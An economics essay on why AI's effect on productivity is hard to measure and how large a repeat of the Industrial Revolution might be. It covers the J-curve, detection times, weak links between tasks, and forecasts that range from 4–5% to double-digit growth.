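Statisticians often estimate the output of a service from the money it earns. Suppose a translation agency uses AI to halve its prices and translates twice as many pages. Its revenue has not changed, so unless statisticians have a good index of translation prices, they record no increase in output. Soto and colleagues give this as one of several reasons AI's effect is hard to measure.

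A survey of American executives gives a further reason to suspect that output is missing from the statistics. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives believed they had made. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, not from lower costs, and price indices tend to miss product improvements. The gap could also mean that executives were too optimistic.

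### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson have proposed that productivity statistics contain a more systematic error, which they call the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to train staff and redesign their procedures. This work is an investment, because it will help them produce more in later years, but standard accounts record only its cost.

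A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million of output a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around AI. The other 95 produce $9.5 million, so measured output per hour falls by 5%. If the five had built an office instead, statisticians would have counted the building as output and recorded no fall. The next year all 100 employees use the new procedures and produce $10.8 million. Measured productivity rises by 14%, although it is only 8% higher than at the start. Part of the 8% is a return on the redesign. Because the redesign was not recorded as capital, growth accounting attributes that return to TFP.

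For the whole economy, the error has two parts:

Measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − (unrecorded investment's share of output × how much faster it grows than output) + (unrecorded capital's share of income × how much faster it grows than recorded inputs)

Early on, firms spend more and more on reorganising but gain little output from it, so the first error is larger and measured growth is too low. Later, the spending levels off and the new procedures raise output, so measured growth is too high. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Syverson reports that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade and the cumulative error could exceed 10%.

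Unrecorded investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. To lower growth by half a percentage point a year in the four years since ChatGPT came out, it would have had to rise by about 2% of output. That is roughly the output the economy would lose if every employee spent an extra 48 minutes of a forty-hour week on reorganisation, almost as much time as workers say AI saves them. Some large companies may be reorganising this much. But most American firms that use AI do so in only a few parts of the business, so the J-curve has probably lowered measured growth by less than half a point a year so far.

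The J-curve also gives no reason to expect the later rise, because a firm that reorganises around a disappointing technology bears the same unrecorded cost and gets nothing for it. Torsten Slok, an economist quoted in Fortune, wrote that there may not be a J-curve for AI.

The current US figures do not show whether measured productivity growth of 2.2% is too high or too low. True growth is higher if firms are still investing heavily in reorganisation, but it may be lower if they are already benefiting from earlier work.

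### When a new good lowers measured growth

Nordhaus's study of light concerned a price index that missed an improvement. The economist Philip Trammell argued in 2026 that GDP can be misleading even if statisticians record every price and quantity correctly. The reason lies in how they combine goods:

Growth of real consumption = sum over goods of (share of spending × growth of quantity)

Suppose an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 3% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and people choose to spend 20% of their income on concerts. The number of concerts does not grow. Consumption now grows by (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 0) = 2.4% a year. People are better off, since they could have kept spending everything on food, but measured growth is permanently lower.

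Measured growth can depend on the order in which inventions arrive, even if the goods available at the end are the same. This happens because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. The order would not matter if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions at every level of income.

Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide for comparing countries in a given year, or the same country over time. But he argues that, between two possible futures up to 2046, we should often prefer the one with slower GDP growth, because it might contain better things. He thinks general-purpose robots that can build copies of themselves could cause an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

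His argument is mainly about periods of twenty years or more, during which people can shift much of their spending to goods that did not exist before. It explains little about growth since 2022, because consumers still spend only a small part of their income on AI. It matters more for later comparisons with Britain, since two economies can change equally deeply yet grow at quite different rates.

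### How long it takes to detect faster growth

Even accurate figures rise and fall for reasons unrelated to technology, and an analyst has to separate a lasting change from these fluctuations. Suppose that annual growth varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and that each year is independent of the last. The average of n years then has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √n. By the usual rule of thumb, an increase is convincing when it is at least two standard errors, which takes:

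Years needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ increase in growth)²

An extra 0.5 points takes (3 ÷ 0.5)² = 36 years, and an extra 2 points takes (3 ÷ 2)² = 2.25 years.

The San Francisco Fed's four quarters of data can roughly replace the assumed 1.5. Their annualised growth rates for labour productivity have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Annual growth is the average of four such rates, so if the quarters are independent, its standard deviation is half that, about 0.95 points. The same calculation for adjusted TFP gives 1.09 points.

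| Standard deviation of annual growth | Extra 0.5 points | Extra 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (assumed) | 36 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.95 (labour productivity) | 15 years | 0.9 years |
| 1.09 (adjusted TFP) | 19 years | 1.2 years |

Four quarters are a very small sample. If the rates follow a normal distribution, a 95% range for the standard deviation of labour productivity growth runs from about 0.5 to 3.6, so the wait to detect an extra 0.5 points of growth could be anywhere from about 5 to 200 years. The four quarters also contain no recession, so the long-run standard deviation is probably higher than 0.95. Even after the calculated wait, the measured increase has only an even chance of exceeding two standard errors, because random variation can make it smaller than the true increase.

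The old average is also an estimate. If an analyst calculates it from the twelve years 2007–2019, its standard error is 0.95 ÷ √12, or 0.28 points. Twice that is more than 0.5, so an extra 0.5 points will never reach two standard errors by this comparison, however many years of later data the analyst collects.

The actual rise in productivity growth, from 1.5% to 2.2%, is about 1.5 standard errors after allowing for uncertainty in both averages. AI's contribution is probably smaller than that rise. Workers' reported time savings imply a gain of at most 0.36 percentage points, which would take 28 years to detect even if the baseline average were known exactly. By contrast, if AI were adding two points a year, the figures would probably show it within two or three years.

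*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) uses a model in which the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth. It puts the probability that the United States was in a fast period at the end of 2025 at 57% using labour productivity and 21% using adjusted TFP. When the model was run with data only up to 1997, after the computer boom had begun, the results were similarly unclear, and labour productivity again gave the higher probability. Today's uncertainty is therefore compatible with the start of a boom. But the 1997 comparison uses a case where a boom is known to have happened, and the model would presumably also give mixed results for a pickup that later faded.

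### What weak figures imply

Bayes' rule shows how far the weak evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose that, before looking at any statistics, a person considers three possibilities equally likely: AI transforms the economy within about a decade, AI transforms it over several decades, or AI is an ordinary technology, useful but not transformative. Federal Reserve staff have raised one version of the third possibility, that generative AI is like the light bulb, an invention with a one-off benefit (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Federal Reserve economists aren't sold that AI will actually make workers more productive*).

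For each possibility, the person then judges how likely it is that the statistics would show no clear effect of AI by now. The final column is each prior multiplied by this probability, then divided by the sum of the three products. The numbers below are an illustration, not estimates.

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of weak statistics so far | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast transformation | 33% | 20% | 10% |
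| Slow transformation | 33% | 90% | 44% |
| Ordinary technology | 33% | 95% | 46% |

The probability of a fast transformation falls by more than two-thirds. The relative odds of a slow transformation and an ordinary technology hardly change, because both would very probably produce weak figures at this stage. Someone who thinks noise and the J-curve could hide even a fast transformation for four years might put the chance of weak figures in that case at 60% instead of 20%. The probability of a fast transformation would then fall only to 24%.

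The result also depends on the priors, and the British example can mislead here because writers choose the Industrial Revolution knowing that it succeeded. Many other technologies had no visible effect on national output, either early on or later. In the 1840s several British railway companies tried the atmospheric railway, in which stationary steam engines pumped air out of a pipe between the rails to pull the train along. Isambard Kingdom Brunel installed it on a line in Devon and gave it up within about a year. Weak early figures would not have been evidence that it was about to transform transport.

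Suppose that only one in ten promising technologies transforms an economy, and that half of those do so quickly and half slowly. The prior probabilities are then 5% for a fast transformation, 5% for a slow one and 90% for an ordinary technology. If weak statistics are as likely in each case as in the table, observing them changes the probabilities to about 1%, 5% and 94%.

The one-in-ten prior is also only an illustration, and AI's odds may well be better than a typical invention's because so many occupations already use it. Britain's growth record can help in choosing the 90% in the table, since it shows how little a transformation may affect national totals at first. Choosing the prior requires a list of technologies that once looked promising, including the failures, and a count of how many transformed an economy.

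## How large a repeat of the Industrial Revolution would be

If AI did for modern economies what mechanisation did for Britain's, how much faster they would grow depends on whether Britain's acceleration is measured in percentage points or as a multiple. In Clancy's figures, income per person grew by 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and by 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913. That is an increase of slightly less than one percentage point, or about fifteenfold. The two measures lead to very different forecasts for a country such as the United States, where income per person already grows by about 2% a year.

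### One percentage point or fifteen times

Adding 0.95 percentage points to 2% growth gives almost 3% a year, while multiplying 2% by fifteen gives 30%. In July 2026 Clancy proposed a third measure, based on how much growth varies from year to year, and it gives 2.8%.

| Measure of the acceleration | New growth rate | Time to double | Income after 30 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 2% | 35 years | 1.8 |
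| Standard deviations (Clancy) | 2.8% | 25 years | 2.3 |
| Percentage points | 2.95% | 24 years | 2.4 |
| Multiple | 30% | 2.6 years | 2,600 |

People who expect explosive growth usually mean that growth will speed up by some multiple. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did for the world economy, and concluded that AI capable of replacing human labour across most work plausibly could.

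The multiple is sensitive to small errors in the income estimates because the earlier growth rate is close to zero. Growth of 0.07% a year raises income by only about a third in 400 years. If true income in 1652 was 10% higher than the estimate, the earlier growth rate was 0.09% and the multiple falls from 15 to 11. If true income was 10% lower, the multiple rises to 23. The acceleration is nearly the same in both cases, at 0.93 percentage points in the first and 0.98 in the second.

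The choice of years matters just as much. British income per person grew by about 0.5% a year from 1650 to 1830 and by 1.2–1.4% afterwards. A similar increase of about two and a half times would take 2% growth to about 5%. Basil Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (2026) gives rounder long-run figures of 0.01% a year at first, 0.1% from about 1750, 1% from about 1870, and 2% in modern times. Repeating either of the first two tenfold jumps would raise growth from 2% to 20% a year, but repeating the most recent doubling would raise it to only 4%.

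Percentage points have the advantage of measuring how much an acceleration raises living standards. An extra 0.95 points of growth a year leaves people about a third richer after thirty years than they would otherwise have been, whether growth started at 0.07% or at 2%. A multiple is the better guide only if whatever causes the acceleration multiplies the existing growth rate.

### Clancy's yardstick

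Pre-industrial incomes rose and fell sharply with harvests and epidemics. Clancy found that single years of growth at ten times the average were common, which is less surprising than it sounds, since ten times 0.07% is only 0.7%. He therefore expresses the British acceleration in standard deviations of annual growth and asks what an equally large change would be now:

New growth rate = modern average + (British acceleration ÷ pre-industrial standard deviation) × modern standard deviation

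Suppose, for illustration, that the pre-industrial standard deviation was 5 percentage points. If growth rates followed a normal distribution, growth would have exceeded 0.7% in about 45% of years. The British acceleration of 0.95 points would equal 0.19 standard deviations. For an acceleration of 0.19 standard deviations to raise modern growth from 2% to 2.8%, the modern standard deviation would have to be about 4.2 points. That is plausible for a record that includes the Great Depression and two world wars, but too high for recent decades. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a repeat of the Industrial Revolution would raise growth to only 2.3%.

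By this yardstick, the equivalent of the Industrial Revolution would, oddly, shrink if governments became better at preventing recessions, because annual growth would vary less even though no technology had changed. Comparing sixty-year averages instead of single years doesn't help. If each year's growth is independent of the last, averaging reduces both standard deviations by the same factor, so the answer is still 2.8%.

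Clancy's measure is better suited to showing how easily people could have noticed the change. Someone living in 1850 could not have distinguished 1% growth from a run of good harvests without many years of data. His calculation also gives good reason not to treat 0.07% as a steady rate that Britain then multiplied by fifteen. But 2.8% is not a forecast of what AI can do, because the strength of a new technology has no obvious connection with how much harvests used to vary.

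### A sudden break or a long acceleration

A multiple would make sense if growth had always tended to speed up as the economy got larger. The economist Michael Kremer made this claim in 1993, and it is now called the hyperbolic growth hypothesis. In its simplest form:

Growth rate = starting rate × (size of the economy ÷ starting size)

If an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, starting at 2% a year, the economy doubles in 25 years and is then growing at 4%. It doubles again in twelve and a half years, then in just over six, and its size becomes infinite after fifty years. No real economy could reach infinite size, but one that followed this rule for even part of the way would grow explosively.

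The usual explanation is a feedback loop. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop stopped working around 1880, when higher output no longer led to more people. AI could restart it if companies spent part of their extra output on more AI systems, and those systems found new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu give a version of this as one of their three reasons for expecting faster growth.

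*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) finds very little support in the historical data for the hypothesis that growth has been accelerating since the first farmers. Garfinkel traces Kremer's estimates for the years between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. Growth did rise in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-running trend. He concludes that there is less reason to expect a future explosion in growth than the hypothesis suggests.

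Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's essay, agreed that the early figures are unreliable but did not accept Garfinkel's conclusion. He argued that people who discard bad data are left with whatever they found plausible beforehand, and he considers continuous acceleration simpler than a series of separate jumps. He also pointed out that growth has sped up since 1500, the period with the best data, and that a model with a few successive constant growth rates fits this acceleration very poorly.

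The record since 1500 is weaker evidence than Christiano suggests, because a single transition from farming to industry would also look like a gradual acceleration in world totals if it took several centuries and reached countries at different times. The British figures do not settle the matter either. Gregory Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes a sudden break, with English productivity growth rising from near zero to near 1% a year within about fifty years of 1800. The estimates by Bouscasse and colleagues show a slower change that began in the seventeenth century. Even a gradual British acceleration would be compatible with Garfinkel's view, since he is asking whether growth had been speeding up for ten thousand years rather than two hundred.

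If the Industrial Revolution was a sudden break, there could also be another one. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* discusses Robin Hanson's idea that economic history is a series of growth modes, of which industry is the latest. On that view, growth in the current mode should be slower than a hyperbolic trend would predict, but a new and much faster mode could begin at some point. But there are only two earlier changes of mode to learn from, to farming and to industry, and the figures for farming are mostly guesses.

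Halperin sees a choice between starting from the last 150 years, when American growth stayed at 2%, and starting from the much longer period in which growth sped up. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may still disagree so much because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. In an earlier Asterisk debate, *The Great Inflection?*, one participant argued from the shorter period that electricity, the chemical industry and computers all transformed the material world without explosive growth.

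Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, argues that growth would probably have slowed from its steady 2% without these technologies, because new ideas get harder to find. His argument appears in 冷眸's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. If he is right, AI could be as important as electricity and still only keep growth at 2% for a few more decades. The right comparison would then be with the slower growth of an economy without AI, and historical growth rates cannot show how slow that would be.

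### From land to labour

A more direct argument for faster growth is that British production came to depend less on land as coal replaced wood and charcoal. In the model by Bouscasse and colleagues, this shift was equivalent to about one percentage point of productivity growth a year in the nineteenth century.

Labour is now the input that firms cannot easily multiply. A company can build a second factory within a few years, but a country cannot double its workforce that fast. If AI systems and robots could do the work, a company could add workers by buying more machines. Growth would then depend less on the size of the population, as British growth came to depend less on land.

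The standard textbook model of growth shows how large the effect could be. Better technology raises output, and people invest some of the increase in more capital, which raises output again. Each round adds less than the last because the number of workers stays the same. The smaller labour's share of income, the less this matters:

Long-run growth of output per worker = TFP growth ÷ labour's share of income

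With TFP growth of 1.2% a year, chosen to match today's 2%, the results are:

| Labour's share of income | Growth of output per worker |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 45% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% |

Growth therefore rises slowly at first and steeply near the end. Labour's share would have to fall to 12% for growth to reach 10% a year this way.

The formula breaks down if production needs no workers at all. Growth then depends on how much the economy invests:

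Growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose an economy invests 30% of its output, $3 of capital produces $1 of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually. The economy then grows by 5% a year (0.30 ÷ 3 − 0.05). If AI doubled the output from each dollar of capital, growth would be 15% (0.30 ÷ 1.5 − 0.05). So even complete automation would produce double-digit growth only if capital were very productive or investment were very high.

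A fast transition could still raise growth much more than these long-run rates suggest. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind Anthropic's three scenarios. In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and growth reaches 15%. The textbook formula gives growth of only 2.7% for that share, so most of the acceleration probably comes from compressing a large one-off gain into a few years and from faster innovation. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, GDP in 2030 exceeds its no-AI level by 32.4% in the extreme scenario, 8.3% in the middle one and 1.6% in the modest one.

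The comparison with land holds only under certain conditions:

- AI has to replace workers in much of the economy. If it only makes them more productive, firms still need more people to expand.
- The replacement itself must need little labour. Coal saved land because mines needed little of it, but data centres, chips and power stations still need engineers, builders and electricians.
- People must spend a large share of their income on what AI produces. Otherwise the automated industries remain too small to affect the total much, as cotton did.
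- Nothing else can become the new bottleneck. If electricity, copper or building land ran short, it would limit growth as labour does now.

A falling labour share would be one sign that these conditions were being met, although the share can also fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators of a transformation and had found no decisive evidence of one by July 2026.

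### Weak links

Jones expects slow change mainly because most production needs many tasks, and an abundance of one is a poor substitute for another. He compares them to the links of a chain. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had become brittle in the cold, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for it.

Consider an economy with two equally important tasks, desk work and physical work. Jones sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.5, and the formula from the software example then becomes:

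Output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ desk work + ½ ÷ physical work)

Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1. If AI doubles the amount of desk work, output rises to 1.33. Ten times as much desk work raises it to 1.82 and a hundred times as much to 1.98. Even an unlimited amount only doubles output, because the economy still has the same number of people laying bricks and bathing patients.

More generally, an unlimited supply of tasks that make up a share s of the economy raises output to 1 ÷ (1 − s) times its old level. If software development is 4% of the economy, as in the earlier illustration, unlimited software would give a country a one-time increase in output of about 4%.

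The limit depends heavily on the elasticity. For two equal tasks, it is:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one task is unlimited |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The value of 0.25 comes from Demirer and colleagues, who estimated it for AI and human effort in software. Nobody can measure it for an economy in which AI does half of all work, because no such economy exists. Substitution may also become easier over time, as people find new ways to use what has become cheap.

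If machines could do every task, the limit would disappear. Doubling both desk work and physical work doubles output, even if one is a poor substitute for the other, so the economy can grow as fast as people can build machines. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links, and some models give growth above 10%.

A single slow task is enough to bring growth back down, though it may take years. If desk work grows by 30% a year and physical work by 2%, output grows by 14% in the first year, 7% in the sixth, 4% in the eleventh and 2.2% in the twenty-first. Growth slows because desk work becomes so abundant that more of it adds little value. This is why *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the working-paper version of Jones's article, holds that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth can accelerate.

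The economy has already absorbed a lot of automation in this way. Jones and Christopher Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), although American growth never moved far from 2% for long. Their simulations of the future range widely. In one result, cited in Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest case, which applies the pace of progress in computer chips to the whole economy, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Weak links therefore make a large acceleration harder but do not rule it out.

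According to a note with 冷眸's translation, Anthropic approached Jones after the article had reached the proof stage, and he began leave from Stanford to work there on 30 June 2026. The job is therefore no reason to discount the article's caution.

### The case for 4–5%

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but do not expect GDP to follow. They think 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline for GDP growth over the next ten to fifteen years, and that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely. They stress that this is not a precise forecast.

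One recommended way to forecast growth is to estimate how much richer people will be, then work out the growth rate. Being twice as rich in fifteen years sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. This is a useful check on casual forecasts but weak evidence about the future, because people judge what is plausible from their experience of 2% growth, and someone in 1700 would have found modern incomes just as hard to believe.

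Their stronger argument is that double-digit growth needs several things to happen together. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what it automates. Firms would have to find buyers for the extra output and invest enough to produce it. AI would also have to speed up research enormously, and cyber incidents caused by AI must not destroy much of the gain.

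The second of these is the weak-link problem from the customer's side. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people may spend the money they save on restaurants, nursing and live music, where output grows slowly. Legal advice would then be a tiny share of spending, so further improvements in it would hardly affect GDP. Falling prices limited cotton's share of the British economy in the same way.

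But some of the conditions may be unnecessary. A one-off gain can produce very high growth for a while if it arrives fast enough, even with weak links and no explosion in research. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* makes this point about automation that takes less than ten years.

Jones's two-task example also leaves out what happens to the desk workers. If they all move to physical work and do it as well as the people already doing it, the amount of physical work doubles, and output rises to four times its old level instead of twice. The table applies the same reasoning to an economy where AI automates 30% or 50% of equally important tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5 and no growth from other sources.

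| Tasks automated | Displaced workers | Total output | Growth if it takes 3 years | Growth if it takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | idle | 1.4 times | 13% a year | 2.4% a year |
| 30% | move to other tasks | 2 times | 27% a year | 4.9% a year |
| 50% | idle | 2 times | 26% a year | 4.7% a year |
| 50% | move to other tasks | 4 times | 59% a year | 9.7% a year |

This is the best reply to Moll and Imas, because it accepts weak links and still produces double-digit growth. GATE, a fuller model of AI and the economy developed by Epoch AI, gives a similar result. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who are at Epoch AI, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that automating about 30% of tasks in GATE can push growth above 20% a year.

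The surge requires displaced workers to find useful work almost at once. A programmer cannot become a nurse in a few months, and hospitals would need more wards, equipment and staff. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The surge also requires AI to take over whole tasks. At present it mostly helps people with them, in about 6% of working hours. Fifteen years therefore looks much more realistic than three for automation on this scale. In the last column of the table, growth is near the range that Moll and Imas propose unless AI takes over half of all tasks.

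Christiano described how growth could still accelerate quickly from a small base. If an automated part of the economy doubled every one to two years, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it made up 10% of the total, and about 10 points one or two years after that. National figures would show little until shortly before the surge. The sector's growth would again be diluted in the total while the sector was small, but this sector would keep its value as it expanded. Christiano thought that complementarity between tasks would slow the process.

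Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% in total over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how much work AI will take over and when, which growth theory cannot settle.

Moll has bet on his view. He loses if US GDP per person rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak so that a rebound from a recession does not count. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Moll would pay $80,000 if he lost and receive $20,000 if he won. At those odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such a year is 20%. Will MacAskill and Dwarkesh Patel have taken the other side, while Robin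 Hanson backs Moll's. Moll would still win if growth were 5% a year from 2027 to 2033, which would make Americans about 40% richer.
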